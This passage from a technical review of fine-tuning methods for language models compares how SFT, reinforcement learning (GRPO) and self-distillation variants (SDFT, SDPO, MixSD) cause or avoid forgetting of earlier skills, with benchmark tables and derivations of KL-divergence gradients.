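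The percentages fit a test of 97 items, so that loss would be only four answers and may be due to chance. At twice the learning rate, both methods forgot badly in the second stage, with tool scores of 8.3% for SFT and 35.1% for SDFT. Thinking Machines conclude that SFT can also retain old skills if it is tuned carefully, and that SDFT's advantage is working over a wider range of settings. They also warn that SDFT will probably work poorly on recent models with long reasoning unless the demonstrations are regenerated for those models.

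### A proof that hints leave other steps alone

*Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) offers a theory of why learning from a teacher with a hint should cause so little forgetting. It models reasoning as a walk through a graph whose nodes are intermediate statements. The nodes form clusters of near-equivalent statements, so moving within a cluster is routine, while moving to another cluster takes a real idea. Each task has its own starting point and its own cluster of correct conclusions.

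A hint lists only the steps between clusters on one correct path. The teacher is the student's distribution over paths, reweighted by how well each path agrees with the hint. At a node that the hint doesn't mention, teacher and student assign the same probabilities to the next step. The divergence and gradient there are zero, so training changes only the few nodes where the hint applies. SFT on a full path trains every step, including routine ones. If the old task usually went from statement a to b and the new examples go from a to an equally good c, SFT makes the step to c more likely and the step to b less likely. The old task's path then becomes less likely for similar inputs too.

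Uemura and Suzuki prove that, under their assumptions, a model trained with self-distillation keeps every essential step it has learned, however many tasks follow. SFT drives the probability of old paths towards zero only if they conflict with the new task. However, self-distillation also preserves the base model's mistakes in routine steps, which SFT would correct.

Much of this conclusion follows from the theory's assumptions. The theory assumes that related tasks never conflict over an essential step, so self-distillation changes only steps where no conflict can arise. It also gives each step in the graph its own parameters, whereas in a real network a change at one step can alter others through shared weights. The base model must already reach the right places with high probability and give every essential step some chance. An experiment that moved Qwen3-1.7B from algebra to probability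 problems agrees with the theory: self-distillation preserved performance on algebra, while SFT didn't. But each hint was designed to alter the teacher at a single mistaken step, and the change was capped at 0.1 nats. A whole worked answer in a prompt may change the teacher's predictions at many more positions.

### Mixing the informed and uninformed model

A teacher that is given the answer may be further from the base model than necessary, even when it writes in the model's own style. *MixSD* (2026) reduces the distance by building each training answer from two versions of the base model. The expert version has the new fact in its prompt, and the naive version doesn't. Each token comes from the naive version with probability λ and otherwise from the expert, and both then continue from the same text.

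The two versions will produce much the same words for most of a sentence, such as "She works for", so it hardly matters which one supplies them. They differ at the employer's name, which only the expert has the information to supply. If the naive version generates the name, the answer may be wrong. A program checks the finished answer, allows up to ten new attempts and discards the example if all of them fail. The answers that pass are then used for ordinary SFT.

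The method is based on the hypothesis that forgetting depends on how improbable the training tokens are under the base model, measured by their average −log probability. In the main test, Qwen3 models had to learn facts about an invented world. Each table cell gives recall of the new facts, then the average score on five benchmarks of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The on-policy baseline is similar to SDFT. It uses a frozen teacher, forward KL and eight sampled answers per prompt.

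| Method | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 / 56.5 | 0 / 82.6 | 0 / 72.2 |
| SFT | 99 / 14.3 | 100 / 43.2 | 100 / 46.1 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 99 / 5.1 | 100 / 60.6 | 99 / 61.8 |
| *MixSD*, λ = 0 | 96 / 8.6 | 99 / 76.4 | 100 / 66.7 |
| *MixSD*, λ = 0.3 | 100 / 39.9 | 94 / 74.3 | 99 / 70.0 |
| *MixSD*, λ = 0.5 | 97 / 40.3 | 89 / 77.5 | 97 / 72.4 |

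With λ = 0, every token comes from the expert, so the method is close to the 2024 rewriting method. For the two larger models, this setting alone gave most of the improvement over SFT. For the smallest model, it did worse than SFT, and only mixing helped.

Some of the comparisons are between models that learned different amounts. On SimpleQA, a set of real factual questions, the four-billion-parameter model learned 18.8% of the answers under SFT but only 10.5% with λ = 0.3, so part of the better retention with λ = 0.3 (76.2 against 26.6) may come from learning less. When the same model learned invented arithmetic operations, training on the mixed answers led to higher accuracy on the operations (89.1% against 72.6% for SFT) and a higher score on the old benchmarks (79.2 against 16.6).

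The token counts support the hypothesis less strongly than they first appear to. In the original answers about the invented world, between 27% and 42% of the tokens had a base-model probability below 0.034%. In the mixed answers with λ = 0.3, the share was between 3% and 8%. But the mixed answers are much longer. For the smallest model, the share fell from 33% to 8% even though the number of these unlikely tokens rose slightly, from 818 to 853. If the share matters rather than the number, the more likely tokens must help prevent forgetting, perhaps because training on them reinforces the model's usual way of writing.

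The errors after SFT suggest that much of the forgetting was a change in how the model responded. In a larger version of the invented world, half of the smallest model's wrong answers on MMLU mentioned fictional people or places from the training data, and nearly all the others were short stock replies without reasoning. Only 0.4% of the wrong answers were coherent attempts, compared with at least 71% after training on mixed answers.

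*MixSD* also compares how strongly forgetting correlates with the size of the weight change and with its direction. It measures direction with a ratio based on the Fisher information, which elastic weight consolidation uses to find important weights. The ratio is high when an update moves the weights mainly in directions to which the base model is sensitive. Across about 40 checkpoints per model size, the ratio's correlation with forgetting was 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57, from the smallest model to the largest. For the squared size of the change, the correlations were 0.34, 0.02 and 0.10. The paper concludes that direction matters more than distance, but its own on-policy baseline is an exception. On the smallest model, that run had a lower ratio than SFT (0.49 against 0.90) but forgot more, and its weights had moved about twenty times as far in squared distance.

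## The view that self-distillation can forget more than reinforcement learning

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues showed that SDFT forgets less than SFT. RL also forgets less than SFT, so matching RL is a harder test for self-distillation. Much of the work comparing the two has used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a close relative of SDFT that learns from feedback on the model's own attempts. Its developers found that it forgot slightly less than GRPO, an RL method, but a later study that trained models on four tasks in a row found that SDPO forgot far more.

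### How SDPO assigns credit

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so if a program fails because of one wrong character, it lowers the probability of the whole program, including the correct lines. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues designed SDPO to locate the mistake (*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, 2026).

The student answers a question several times, and a program checks the answers. The teacher is the same model with extra text in its prompt: a correct solution from another of the student's attempts, an error message, or both. As in SDFT, the teacher writes nothing and only scores the student's answer token by token. The loss is also the same reverse KL, with the extra text, f, in place of the demonstration. Minimising it amounts to a policy-gradient step in which each possible token v has its own advantage. With hₜ for the part of the answer before position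 t, this is

A(v) = log( π(v | x, f, hₜ) / π(v | x, hₜ) ).

In one of Hübotter and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, the model writes code that includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose the student gives "+ 1" a probability of 0.9 and a closing bracket 0.1 at the point where the code adds 1 to n, and the teacher reverses these probabilities. The advantages are −2.20 for "+ 1" and +2.20 for the bracket, and they are close to zero wherever the teacher and student agree. SDPO can also learn from error messages when every attempt at a question fails, whereas GRPO gets no training signal in that case.

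In practice, SDPO computes an advantage for each of the 100 most likely tokens at each position, plus one for all other tokens combined. A 1,000-token answer therefore has 101,000 advantages, compared with one in GRPO. To keep training stable, Hübotter and colleagues used a slowly changing teacher. They also replaced the KL divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences from the teacher and the student to the midpoint between them.

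On competitive programming problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, and GRPO raised it to 41.2%. The model's average score on other benchmarks, which covered instruction-following, open-ended requests and general knowledge, fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and to 41.8 with GRPO. The model thus learned more and forgot slightly less with SDPO. But the 0.6-point difference in forgetting is small, and the model learned only one task, with the same 131 questions for training and testing.

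### Four tasks in a row

In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues compared the two methods over longer training. Their main model was Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which has four billion parameters and reasons at length before it answers. In the main SDPO runs, the teacher's weights stayed frozen and the loss covered only the final response, not the reasoning before it. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty. The next table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over eight attempts per question, after training on mathematics alone.

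| Benchmark | Base model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (contest mathematics) | 32.7 | 44.7 | 56.4 |
| Math500 (mathematics) | 73.9 | 76.8 | 84.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 62.9 | 62.8 | 58.7 |
| SciKnowEval (science) | 50.5 | 51.3 | 47.4 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 81.6 | 80.8 | 74.5 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 86.0 | 85.7 | 85.5 |

SDPO gained about twice as much as GRPO on AIME, but its science and logic scores fell. Its tool-call and programming scores rose slightly, which kept its average change over all eight benchmarks outside mathematics to −0.9 points, compared with +1.7 for GRPO.

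The gap became much larger when training continued through science, tool calls and programming. These are the scores at the end of the sequence:

| Benchmark | Base model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 32.7 | 57.3 | 34.4 |
| SciKnowEval | 50.5 | 61.9 | 70.7 |
| GPQA | 62.9 | 64.6 | 51.8 |
| ToolAlpaca (tool calls) | 48.9 | 57.7 | 9.9 |
| Programming | 56.4 | 64.7 | 61.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 81.6 | 89.5 | 72.2 |
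| Average of ten benchmarks | 61.6 | 69.9 | 52.6 |

GRPO ended above the base model on all ten benchmarks, and its AIME score kept rising while it trained on other subjects. SDPO lost nearly all of its gain in mathematics but kept its gain in science. Its worst result was on tool calls, which it failed to learn in the first place. Its score fell from 48.5% to 37.4% during the tool-call stage, then to 9.9% during the programming stage. When SDPO trained on tool calls starting from the base model, it raised the score to 55.5%.

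A variant whose EMA teacher moved 5% of the way toward the student's weights at each step scored close to zero on everything after the third stage. It endlessly repeated the typesetting command that puts a box around a final answer, which was required in the mathematics and science prompts but not in the tool-call prompts. *Denser ≠ Better* attributes this to a feedback loop in which the student overuses the command, the updated teacher gives it a higher probability, and the next update makes the student more likely to use it. The measured divergence between teacher and student fell sharply during the third stage, as one would expect if both had come to produce the same meaningless output.

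The researchers tried two ways of preventing the collapse. When they made programming the third stage instead of tool calls, the model kept most of its other abilities, but its tool-call scores still fell below 1%. When they left a random 75% of the tokens out of the loss, the average score after the third stage was 23.5% instead of 0.05%, but the model again lost its ability to make tool calls. Training on fewer tokens reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it, so the number of tokens in the loss can't be the whole explanation.

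The training settings may explain some of the difference between SDPO and GRPO. SDPO used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 32 questions per step, while GRPO used 10⁻⁶ and eight. *Denser ≠ Better* took the learning rates from Hübotter and colleagues, so it compared the methods roughly as practitioners would run them. But Wu and colleagues had found that lowering the learning rate alone removed most of the forgetting in SFT, and *Denser ≠ Better* does not report how much SDPO forgets at GRPO's learning rate.

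SDPO also learned more than GRPO. When the researchers moved the weights of the mathematics-trained SDPO model halfway back to the base model's, it still scored 51.7% on AIME, well above GRPO, and its GPQA score recovered to 62.3%. Its logic puzzle score recovered only to 76.4%. Much of SDPO's extra forgetting after a single task may therefore result from learning more. That can't explain the results at the end of the sequence, where SDPO was behind GRPO on mathematics and tool calls as well.

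### Which tasks suffer most

SDPO did the most harm to tasks that were moderately different from the training task. *Denser ≠ Better* measured the distance between two sets of questions by converting each question into a vector with an embedding model and computing the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when the two sets of vectors have the same distribution. Tasks at distances below about 0.05 or above about 0.4 mostly improved, and the largest losses were in between. The proposed reason is that these tasks are close enough to the training task for training to change how the model handles them, but too different to benefit.

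This resembles the mixture model, in which training affects an old component that overlaps with the new one but not a distant one. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because four of the six intermediate cases that the researchers single out are GPQA. GPQA scores fell after SDPO training on any of the four domains, so the benchmark may simply be easy to damage. Logic puzzles are more informative because their distance varied more, though they are only one benchmark, tested with a handful of training sets. Scores on them fell 7.1 points after training on mathematics, at a distance of 0.22, but rose 8.2 after science, at 0.33, and 4.9 after tool calls, at 0.43.

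### How far the weights and answers moved

The weights moved further under SDPO than under GRPO. For each weight matrix, the researchers compared the singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix passes on different directions of its input, and measured how far the main directions had rotated. GRPO changed both least. SDPO with a frozen teacher changed them more, the EMA variant still more, and a version that included the reasoning in the loss changed them most. Vector representations of the model's answers to AIME problems also moved further from their starting point under SDPO.

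A learning rate ten times as high should cause larger weight changes whatever the loss. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal had also found that weight change predicts forgetting poorly. A shift in the vectors of a model's answers is more relevant to the drift account, but it measures how different the texts are, not the KL divergence between the two models' output distributions.

### Excess drift

A correct-or-wrong reward scores all correct answers equally, so RL has no pressure from the reward to favor one over another. A teacher with a solution in its prompt gives some correct answers higher probability than others, and a student trained to match it will drift further than the task requires, which *Denser ≠ Better* states as a theorem.

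Fix a prompt, and let z be the base model's success rate on it. Suppose the student comes to match the teacher exactly, with the distribution T over answers and success rate α. Of all distributions with that success rate, the one closest to the base model is

Q(y) = π₀(y) · w(y), with w(y) = α/z for correct answers and (1 − α)/(1 − z) for wrong ones.

Multiplying and dividing by Q inside the logarithm splits the teacher's distance from the base model into two parts:

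KL(T ‖ π₀) = Σ T(y) log( T(y) / Q(y) ) + Σ T(y) log w(y).

The first sum is KL(T ‖ Q). In the second, w has one value for all correct answers and another for all wrong ones, so the sum depends only on the success rate. It equals α log(α/z) + (1 − α) log((1 − α)/(1 − z)), which is also KL(Q ‖ π₀). Therefore

KL(T ‖ π₀) − KL(Q ‖ π₀) = KL(T ‖ Q).

By the chain rule, the right-hand side is a sum over positions in the answer:

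KL(T ‖ Q) = E[ Σₜ KL( T(· | hₜ) ‖ Q(· | hₜ) ) ], with y from T.

The excess is zero only if the teacher agrees with Q at every point its answers reach.

Take a prompt with two equally good answers, A and B, and a wrong answer, C. The teacher has seen A.

| Distribution | A | B | C | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Closest with 90% success | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
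| Teacher shown A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.68 |

The teacher and the closest distribution both succeed 90% of the time, but the teacher is 0.31 nats further from the base model, only because it favours A. If the first word shows which answer will follow, all of that extra distance arises at that word.

The outcome changes if the teacher is given A half of the time and B the other half. The student can't match both versions of the teacher, because its prompt doesn't show which solution the teacher was given. Forward KL is lowest when the student matches their average, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, which is exactly the closest distribution. The excess drift disappears, but the loss cannot fall below 0.31 nats, because each version of the teacher is that far from the average. *DemoPSD* (2026), building on a proof in *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026), describes this irreducible part as the mutual information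 between the next token and the solution that only the teacher is given. Early in training, the useful part of the signal dominates. Once the student is close to the average, the signal mostly pulls it towards whichever solution the teacher was given, and the student starts to write as if it had been given one too. In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, models began to refer to a "reference solution" that was not in their prompt. They did this increasingly often over 100 training steps, while accuracy on test questions peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined.

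When the solutions in the teacher's prompt are drawn from the student's own successes, common approaches appear there more often than rare ones. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation for mathematics, describes an experiment in which this made common solutions even more common. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, but its chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%.

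The theorem does not show that SDPO drifts further than GRPO. The proof does not depend on T being a teacher, so the same equation holds for any model with success rate α, including one trained with GRPO, which tends to exaggerate the model's initial preferences. Measurements are needed to determine which method has the larger excess drift. *Denser ≠ Better* also assumes that excess drift leads to forgetting, based on the relation that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found in their experiments.

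### Damage to reasoning

Hübotter and colleagues describe shorter reasoning as one of SDPO's advantages. On one chemistry question, their GRPO model wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait" 25 times, and got the answer wrong, while the SDPO model answered correctly in 764 tokens. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same shortening makes models worse at mathematics.

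They first measured how a solution in the prompt changes a model's writing. On 100 problems that were hard for a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, the model averaged 13,054 tokens per answer, was right 30% of the time, and used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" about 183 times. With a full solution in its prompt, it was right 98% of the time, in 1,873 tokens and with about nine such words. The solution makes hesitation unnecessary, but the student has to answer without it. When the student copies this confident style, it also becomes less likely to notice its own mistakes.

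To see whether the style itself does harm, Kim and colleagues ran SFT on two sets of 800 correct answers, both written by the model. Training on answers written without help lowered its score on the 2024 AIME only slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%. Training on answers written with the solution in view lowered it to 20.2%. With SDPO in place of SFT, the AIME score fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly. Kim and colleagues then penalised the hesitation words directly during GRPO. Answers became shorter and scores fell, though less than under SDPO. This is the best evidence that losing those words is a cause of the damage.

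*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar result. The same seven-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME fell from 50% to 30% after SFT on 800 of its own solutions without expressions of uncertainty. The difference is six problems out of 30, and Robert and Qader warn that AIME scores can vary by up to 15 points between two random seeds. Three other models' scores also fell.

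Kim and colleagues attribute SDPO's strong results in chemistry to the narrow range of questions. The chemistry set has only six types of question, while their mathematics set has 14,000 different problems, and the test problems are of still other types. On a narrow task, a model can learn what to do and has little need to check its work. When they trained on 128 problems or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with answers up to eight times shorter. But on contest problems outside the training set, scores fell most after training on the smallest sets.

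Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, tested self-distillation on five models that reason at length, using a frozen teacher that saw a full reference solution. All five got worse at contest mathematics, by 0.8 to 6.4 points. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, fell from an average accuracy of 37.2% to 30.8%. From the same starting point, it improved to 39.2% when its teacher was a larger model that saw only the question, but fell to 35.0% when that larger teacher also saw the solution. The damage therefore came from giving the teacher information that the student lacked, not from on-policy distillation itself.

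The self-distilled models lost accuracy only when they were allowed long answers. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, they did as well as the base models or better, but they fell behind at limits of 32,000 and above. A teacher that saw only the final answer did less harm than one that saw the whole solution. Kaur and colleagues also found that, in one passage that led to a correct answer, the informed teacher gave the word "but" a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student did. They don't claim to have shown that this suppression causes the loss of accuracy.

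Their results suggest another explanation for SDPO's large AIME gain in *Denser ≠ Better*. Both groups tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. The base model scored 80.4% on the 2024 and 2025 contests with up to 38,912 tokens per answer, but 32.7% in *Denser ≠ Better*, which limited answers in training to 14,336 tokens. If the tests there had a similar limit, the base model probably often ran out of tokens before finishing, and SDPO may have raised the score largely by making its reasoning short enough to fit. That would explain why SDPO training on programming also raised the AIME score, to 49.6%. With the longer limit, self-distillation on mathematics lowered the model's scores, to 78.7% and 73.1%.

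Kim and colleagues and Kaur and colleagues both trained and tested on mathematics, so they found damage to the ability being trained, not forgetting of an unrelated one. But a model also needs to check its work in science and logic, the two areas that got worse after SDPO on mathematics. *Denser ≠ Better* reports that when the loss included the reasoning, the AIME score after mathematics training was 38.1% instead of 56.4%, and accuracy on a separate tool-call benchmark fell from 77.7% to 66.5%. After training on tool calls, where the reasoning is short and follows a fixed format, including it raised accuracy on that benchmark from 76.0% to 80.6%.

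### The defenders' reply

The two sides have mostly compared self-distillation with different methods, so their findings can both be true. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues found that it forgets less than SFT, and *Denser ≠ Better* found that it forgets more than GRPO. *Denser ≠ Better* includes all three methods in only one sequence, with a Qwen3-4B model that doesn't reason at length. Average accuracy started at 51.6% and ended at 71.8% with GRPO, 11.6% with SDPO and 0.0% with SFT. This order fits both findings, but SFT fell to zero on every benchmark, so these settings are a poor guide to the results of careful training.

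A defender of SDFT can also object that SDPO is a different method, because its teacher sees feedback instead of an expert demonstration. In *Denser ≠ Better*, however, the SDPO teacher's prompt contained a correct solution, so both teachers saw a worked answer. The remaining difference is that the student wrote SDPO's solutions and an expert wrote SDFT's. Davion and Rui (2026) varied the source of the teacher's text in *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a frozen teacher that saw a demonstration, feedback on an earlier attempt, or a rephrased question, each written by either a larger model or the model itself.

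The text's content affected the KL divergence per token from the base model much more than its source did. Changing the content while keeping the source typically changed the divergence by a factor of seven, and demonstrations often caused the most divergence. Changing the source typically changed it by a factor of only 1.4. The source can therefore explain little of the large difference between SDFT's and SDPO's results. The excess-drift argument even applies more directly to SDFT, which uses a fixed demonstration for each prompt, than to SDPO, whose solutions vary.

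Davion and Rui also give the defenders some support. Average accuracy on five older benchmarks changed by no more than three points in any of their 27 runs, and drift per token was only weakly related to the loss. But each model learned a single task, by training a small set of added weights, and none of the five benchmarks requires long reasoning. These conditions were close to those in which SDPO had also done little damage.

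The choice of model and task may matter more than the teacher's prompt. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues worked mainly with an instruction-tuned model and tasks with fairly short answers, and Kaur and colleagues found that self-distillation helps such models more reliably than models that reason at length. But SDFT improved Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, on medical questions without shortening its answers much. And in *Denser ≠ Better*, the model that doesn't reason at length fared worst, falling from 50.0% to 35.8% on AIME after SDPO training on mathematics. That model has no separate reasoning section for the loss to leave out, so training covered everything it wrote.

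*Denser ≠ Better* concludes that self-distillation works well as long as the teacher stays stable and its signal at each token is reliable. But in the paper's experiments, SDPO lost tool calls and most of its gain in mathematics even with a frozen teacher, so stability is not enough. Reliability is harder to test, because no one can tell before training which of a teacher's preferences help with the task and which only reflect the solution it has seen. The effect of the learning rate is easier to check. Comparing SDPO and GRPO at equal accuracy on the new task, as Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal did with SFT and RL, would show how much of the extra forgetting comes from the method and how much from the size of its steps.

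## Whether the direction of KL or the source of the training text matters

GRPO, SDFT and SDPO all train a model on text it has just written, but they cause very different amounts of forgetting, so training on a model's own text isn't enough to prevent forgetting. The usual comparison of SFT with RL can't isolate the cause, because the two methods differ in who writes the text, which direction of KL the loss corresponds to, and which answers the training favours.

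### Three separate choices

When a student model learns from a teacher's next-token probabilities, the source of the training text determines the contexts in which the student is corrected. Text written by the student includes its own mistakes, while a dataset of good answers includes only the contexts that occur in those answers. The direction of KL determines how strongly a disagreement at one position changes each token's probability. The target is the teacher's probabilities on all the training prompts, which the student would match if training succeeded completely.

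Researchers can pair either source of training text with either direction of KL at the token level, but only two of the four pairings add up to a KL divergence between whole answers.

| Who writes the text | Forward KL at each token | Reverse KL at each token |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Forward KL over whole answers | A hybrid |
| Student | A hybrid | Reverse KL over whole answers |

The hybrids are still usable losses, and they reach zero when student and teacher agree at every point in the text. SDFT is often one of them, because Shenfeld and colleagues reported that forward KL on student-written text worked best in practice, although they gave no figures. Their released code computed reverse KL, and Zhu, An and colleagues switched it to forward KL before using SDFT as a baseline in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). This leaves some doubt about which direction produced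 the published SDFT scores. SDPO used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Much of the evidence about self-distillation is therefore weak evidence about reverse KL.

### Who writes the text

Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's current answers and lowers the probability of bad ones. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four objectives to find out which difference matters.

| Who writes the text | Good answers only | Good and bad answers |
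|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| A fixed dataset | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce is policy-gradient RL that gives correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong answers a weight of 0, so only correct answers contribute to the loss. SimPO trains on fixed pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, which train on the model's own text, kept more of the old abilities, changed the outputs less, and reached higher accuracy on the new task than the other two methods. SimPO forgot more than they did even though its loss includes bad answers. SimPO's loss also differs from GRPO's in form, so the cleaner comparison is between 1–0 Reinforce and SFT.

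Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion by testing training without some of GRPO's components. Forgetting usually stayed low when they removed the KL penalty, and it also stayed low when they replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, an older and simpler policy-gradient method that doesn't compare the answers within a group. They then tried to give SFT the same benefit by having the model write new training answers at the start of each epoch (one pass through the prompts). This reduced forgetting substantially, although answers written once, before training, had not done so reliably. Approximately on-policy text may therefore be enough, which matters because writing new answers at every step takes a lot of compute.

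Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, also found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, but they attribute this to the form of the RL update. Shenfeld and colleagues describe this as an explanation based on negative examples and say that their four-way test contradicts it. However, Lai and colleagues emphasize that the size of the update depends on the variance of the reward, and the test provides less evidence about that.

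To see why, suppose the reward is 1 or 0 and the model solves a prompt with probability s. Let C be the average of ∇log π over its correct answers and W the average over its wrong ones. If training subtracts the mean reward, the average update is

E[(r − s) ∇log π] = s(1 − s) · (C − W).

The factor s(1 − s) is the variance of the reward. It is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time and 0.0099 when it succeeds 99% of the time, so training nearly stops on prompts the model almost always solves. By contrast, SFT on a fixed answer keeps raising that answer's probability even if the model already solves the prompt every time using different wording.

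But reward variance also limits the updates in 1–0 Reinforce. The average of ∇log π over all of a model's own answers is zero, because their probabilities add up to one. So sC + (1 − s)W = 0, and the right-hand side above simplifies to sC, the average update of 1–0 Reinforce. Wrong answers lose probability under that method too, because correct ones gain it. The four-way test therefore shows that the loss doesn't need explicit negative examples, but it can't rule out an effect of reward variance, which limits the updates in both methods that forgot little.

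SFT on correct answers that the model has just written helps to separate the explanations, because its average update is C, without the factor s. On a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time, that update is 20 times as large as the one from 1–0 Reinforce. It still shrinks as the model masters the prompt, because C approaches zero when almost every answer is correct. Chen and colleagues' success with regenerated answers therefore suggests that a model doesn't need RL's small steps on hard prompts. On-policy sampling itself shrinks the updates on mastered prompts, so the two explanations overlap more than the dispute suggests.

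A model's own text is similar in style to what it already writes and up to date with its current weights. Fixed oracle labels were enough in ParityMNIST, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest that language models also benefit from up-to-date text.

### Changing the writer while keeping the divergence

A test of whether the source of the training text matters should use the same teacher and the same divergence on different texts. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Fewer Tokens, More Self-Teaching*, using Qwen3.5-4B, a model that reads images as well as text. To save computation, they gave the student only 5% of the tokens that encode an image, while the teacher, a frozen copy, received all of them. Before training, the student kept 68.6% of the full model's performance, averaged over nine benchmarks. Training with the Jensen–Shannon divergence raised this to 77.6% on fixed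 answers and to 82.3% on the student's own answers.

This is good evidence that the source of the text matters for learning, though the run on the student's text used eight new answers to each question, so some of its advantage may come from variety. It provides little evidence about forgetting, because the student was learning to recover abilities it had lost when image tokens were taken away.

Zhu and colleagues did measure forgetting. Their method, Gold-Conditioned Distillation (GCD), is close to SDFT but trains the student on a fixed reference answer instead of one the student generates. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student, and its prompt contains the whole reference answer and an instruction to repeat it. Both GCD and their version of SDFT used forward KL. In the next table, "new" is accuracy on tool calls after training on them, and "old" is the average score on five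 general benchmarks.

| Model | Before, new / old | Fixed text (GCD), new / old | Student's text (SDFT), new / old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 34.0 / 64.4 | 66.3 / 59.7 | 55.7 / 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 36.1 / 62.0 | 71.1 / 57.7 | 60.8 / 60.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.6 / 66.0 | 67.0 / 64.8 | 35.1 / 66.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 55.7 / 63.6 | 65.0 / 61.2 | 63.9 / 59.1 |

The first three models forgot less when they trained on their own text, but they also learned less, and the Llama model got worse at the new task. Only Qwen3-8B-Base learned about equally well from both kinds of text, and it forgot more when it trained on its own. The extra forgetting came entirely from instruction-following, where its score fell from 40.8 to 17.1 with its own text and to 32.2 with fixed text. On the other four benchmarks it did slightly better with its own text. These results don't support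 a simple rule that training a model on its own text protects old abilities, but they don't refute it either, because the two teachers had different instructions and the two methods mostly reached different levels of accuracy on the new task.

### How each direction moves a token

The direction of KL affects how training changes the model's logits. Let π(k) be the student's probability for token k at some position, q(k) the teacher's, and z(k) the student's logit. Increasing z(k) raises log π(k) at a rate of 1 − π(k) and lowers the log-probability of every other token at a rate of π(k).

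Forward KL is Σ q(v) log(q(v)/π(v)), and only its log π(v) terms depend on the student. Gradient descent therefore pushes z(k) by

−π(k) · Σ q(v) + q(k) = q(k) − π(k).

This is the same formula as for SFT, with the teacher's probabilities in place of a single example token.

Reverse KL is Σ π(v) log(π(v)/q(v)). The student's probabilities now appear both inside the logarithm and as weights outside it. The contributions from inside the logarithm cancel, because the changes in the probabilities sum to zero. What remains is a push on z(k) of

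π(k) · [log(q(k)/π(k)) + KL(π ‖ q)].

Pang, Deng and colleagues (2026) derive both formulas in *LEAF-OPD*. They point out that, because of the factor π(k), reverse KL hardly pushes a token's logit if the student gives that token almost no probability, however much probability the teacher gives it.

Take a position with only two possible tokens. The student gives the new token a probability of 0.001 and the old one 0.999, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Forward KL pushes the new token's logit by

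0.9 − 0.001 = 0.899.

For reverse KL, the divergence is 0.999 ln(0.999/0.1) + 0.001 ln(0.001/0.9) = 2.292, and the log ratio for the new token is ln(0.9/0.001) = 6.802. The push is

0.001 × (6.802 + 2.292) = 0.0091,

or about a hundredth as much. The old token's logit receives the same push with the opposite sign. Reverse KL therefore leaves the old habit almost untouched, and for the same reason it barely teaches the new one.

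The difference depends on how much probability the student already gives the new token.

| Student's probability for the new token | Push under forward KL | Push under reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.067 |
| 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.0091 |
| 0.000001 | 0.90 | 0.000016 |

When the student splits its probability about evenly between the two tokens, reverse KL gives a larger gradient than forward KL. The reverse-KL gradient becomes tiny only when the student puts nearly all its probability on another token. It grows as the new token gains probability, so the student can still learn after a slow start. If training follows the gradient of the two logits continuously, raising the new token's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 4.5 units of training time under forward KL and 64 under reverse KL, or 14 times as long. Optimisers such as Adam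 rescale the gradients of the weights, which can shrink a difference in overall size but doesn't restore the balance between tokens to which the student gives substantial probability and tokens to which it doesn't.

With more than two tokens, reverse KL can even raise a token's logit when the teacher gives that token a lower probability than the student does. Suppose the student gives three tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001, and the teacher gives them 0.09, 0.02 and 0.89. Forward KL pushes their logits by −0.81, −0.08 and +0.89, raising only the logit of the teacher's most likely token. Reverse KL pushes them by −0.071, +0.062 and +0.009. At first, most of the increase goes to the student's second most likely token, although the teacher gives that token only a fifth of the student's probability.

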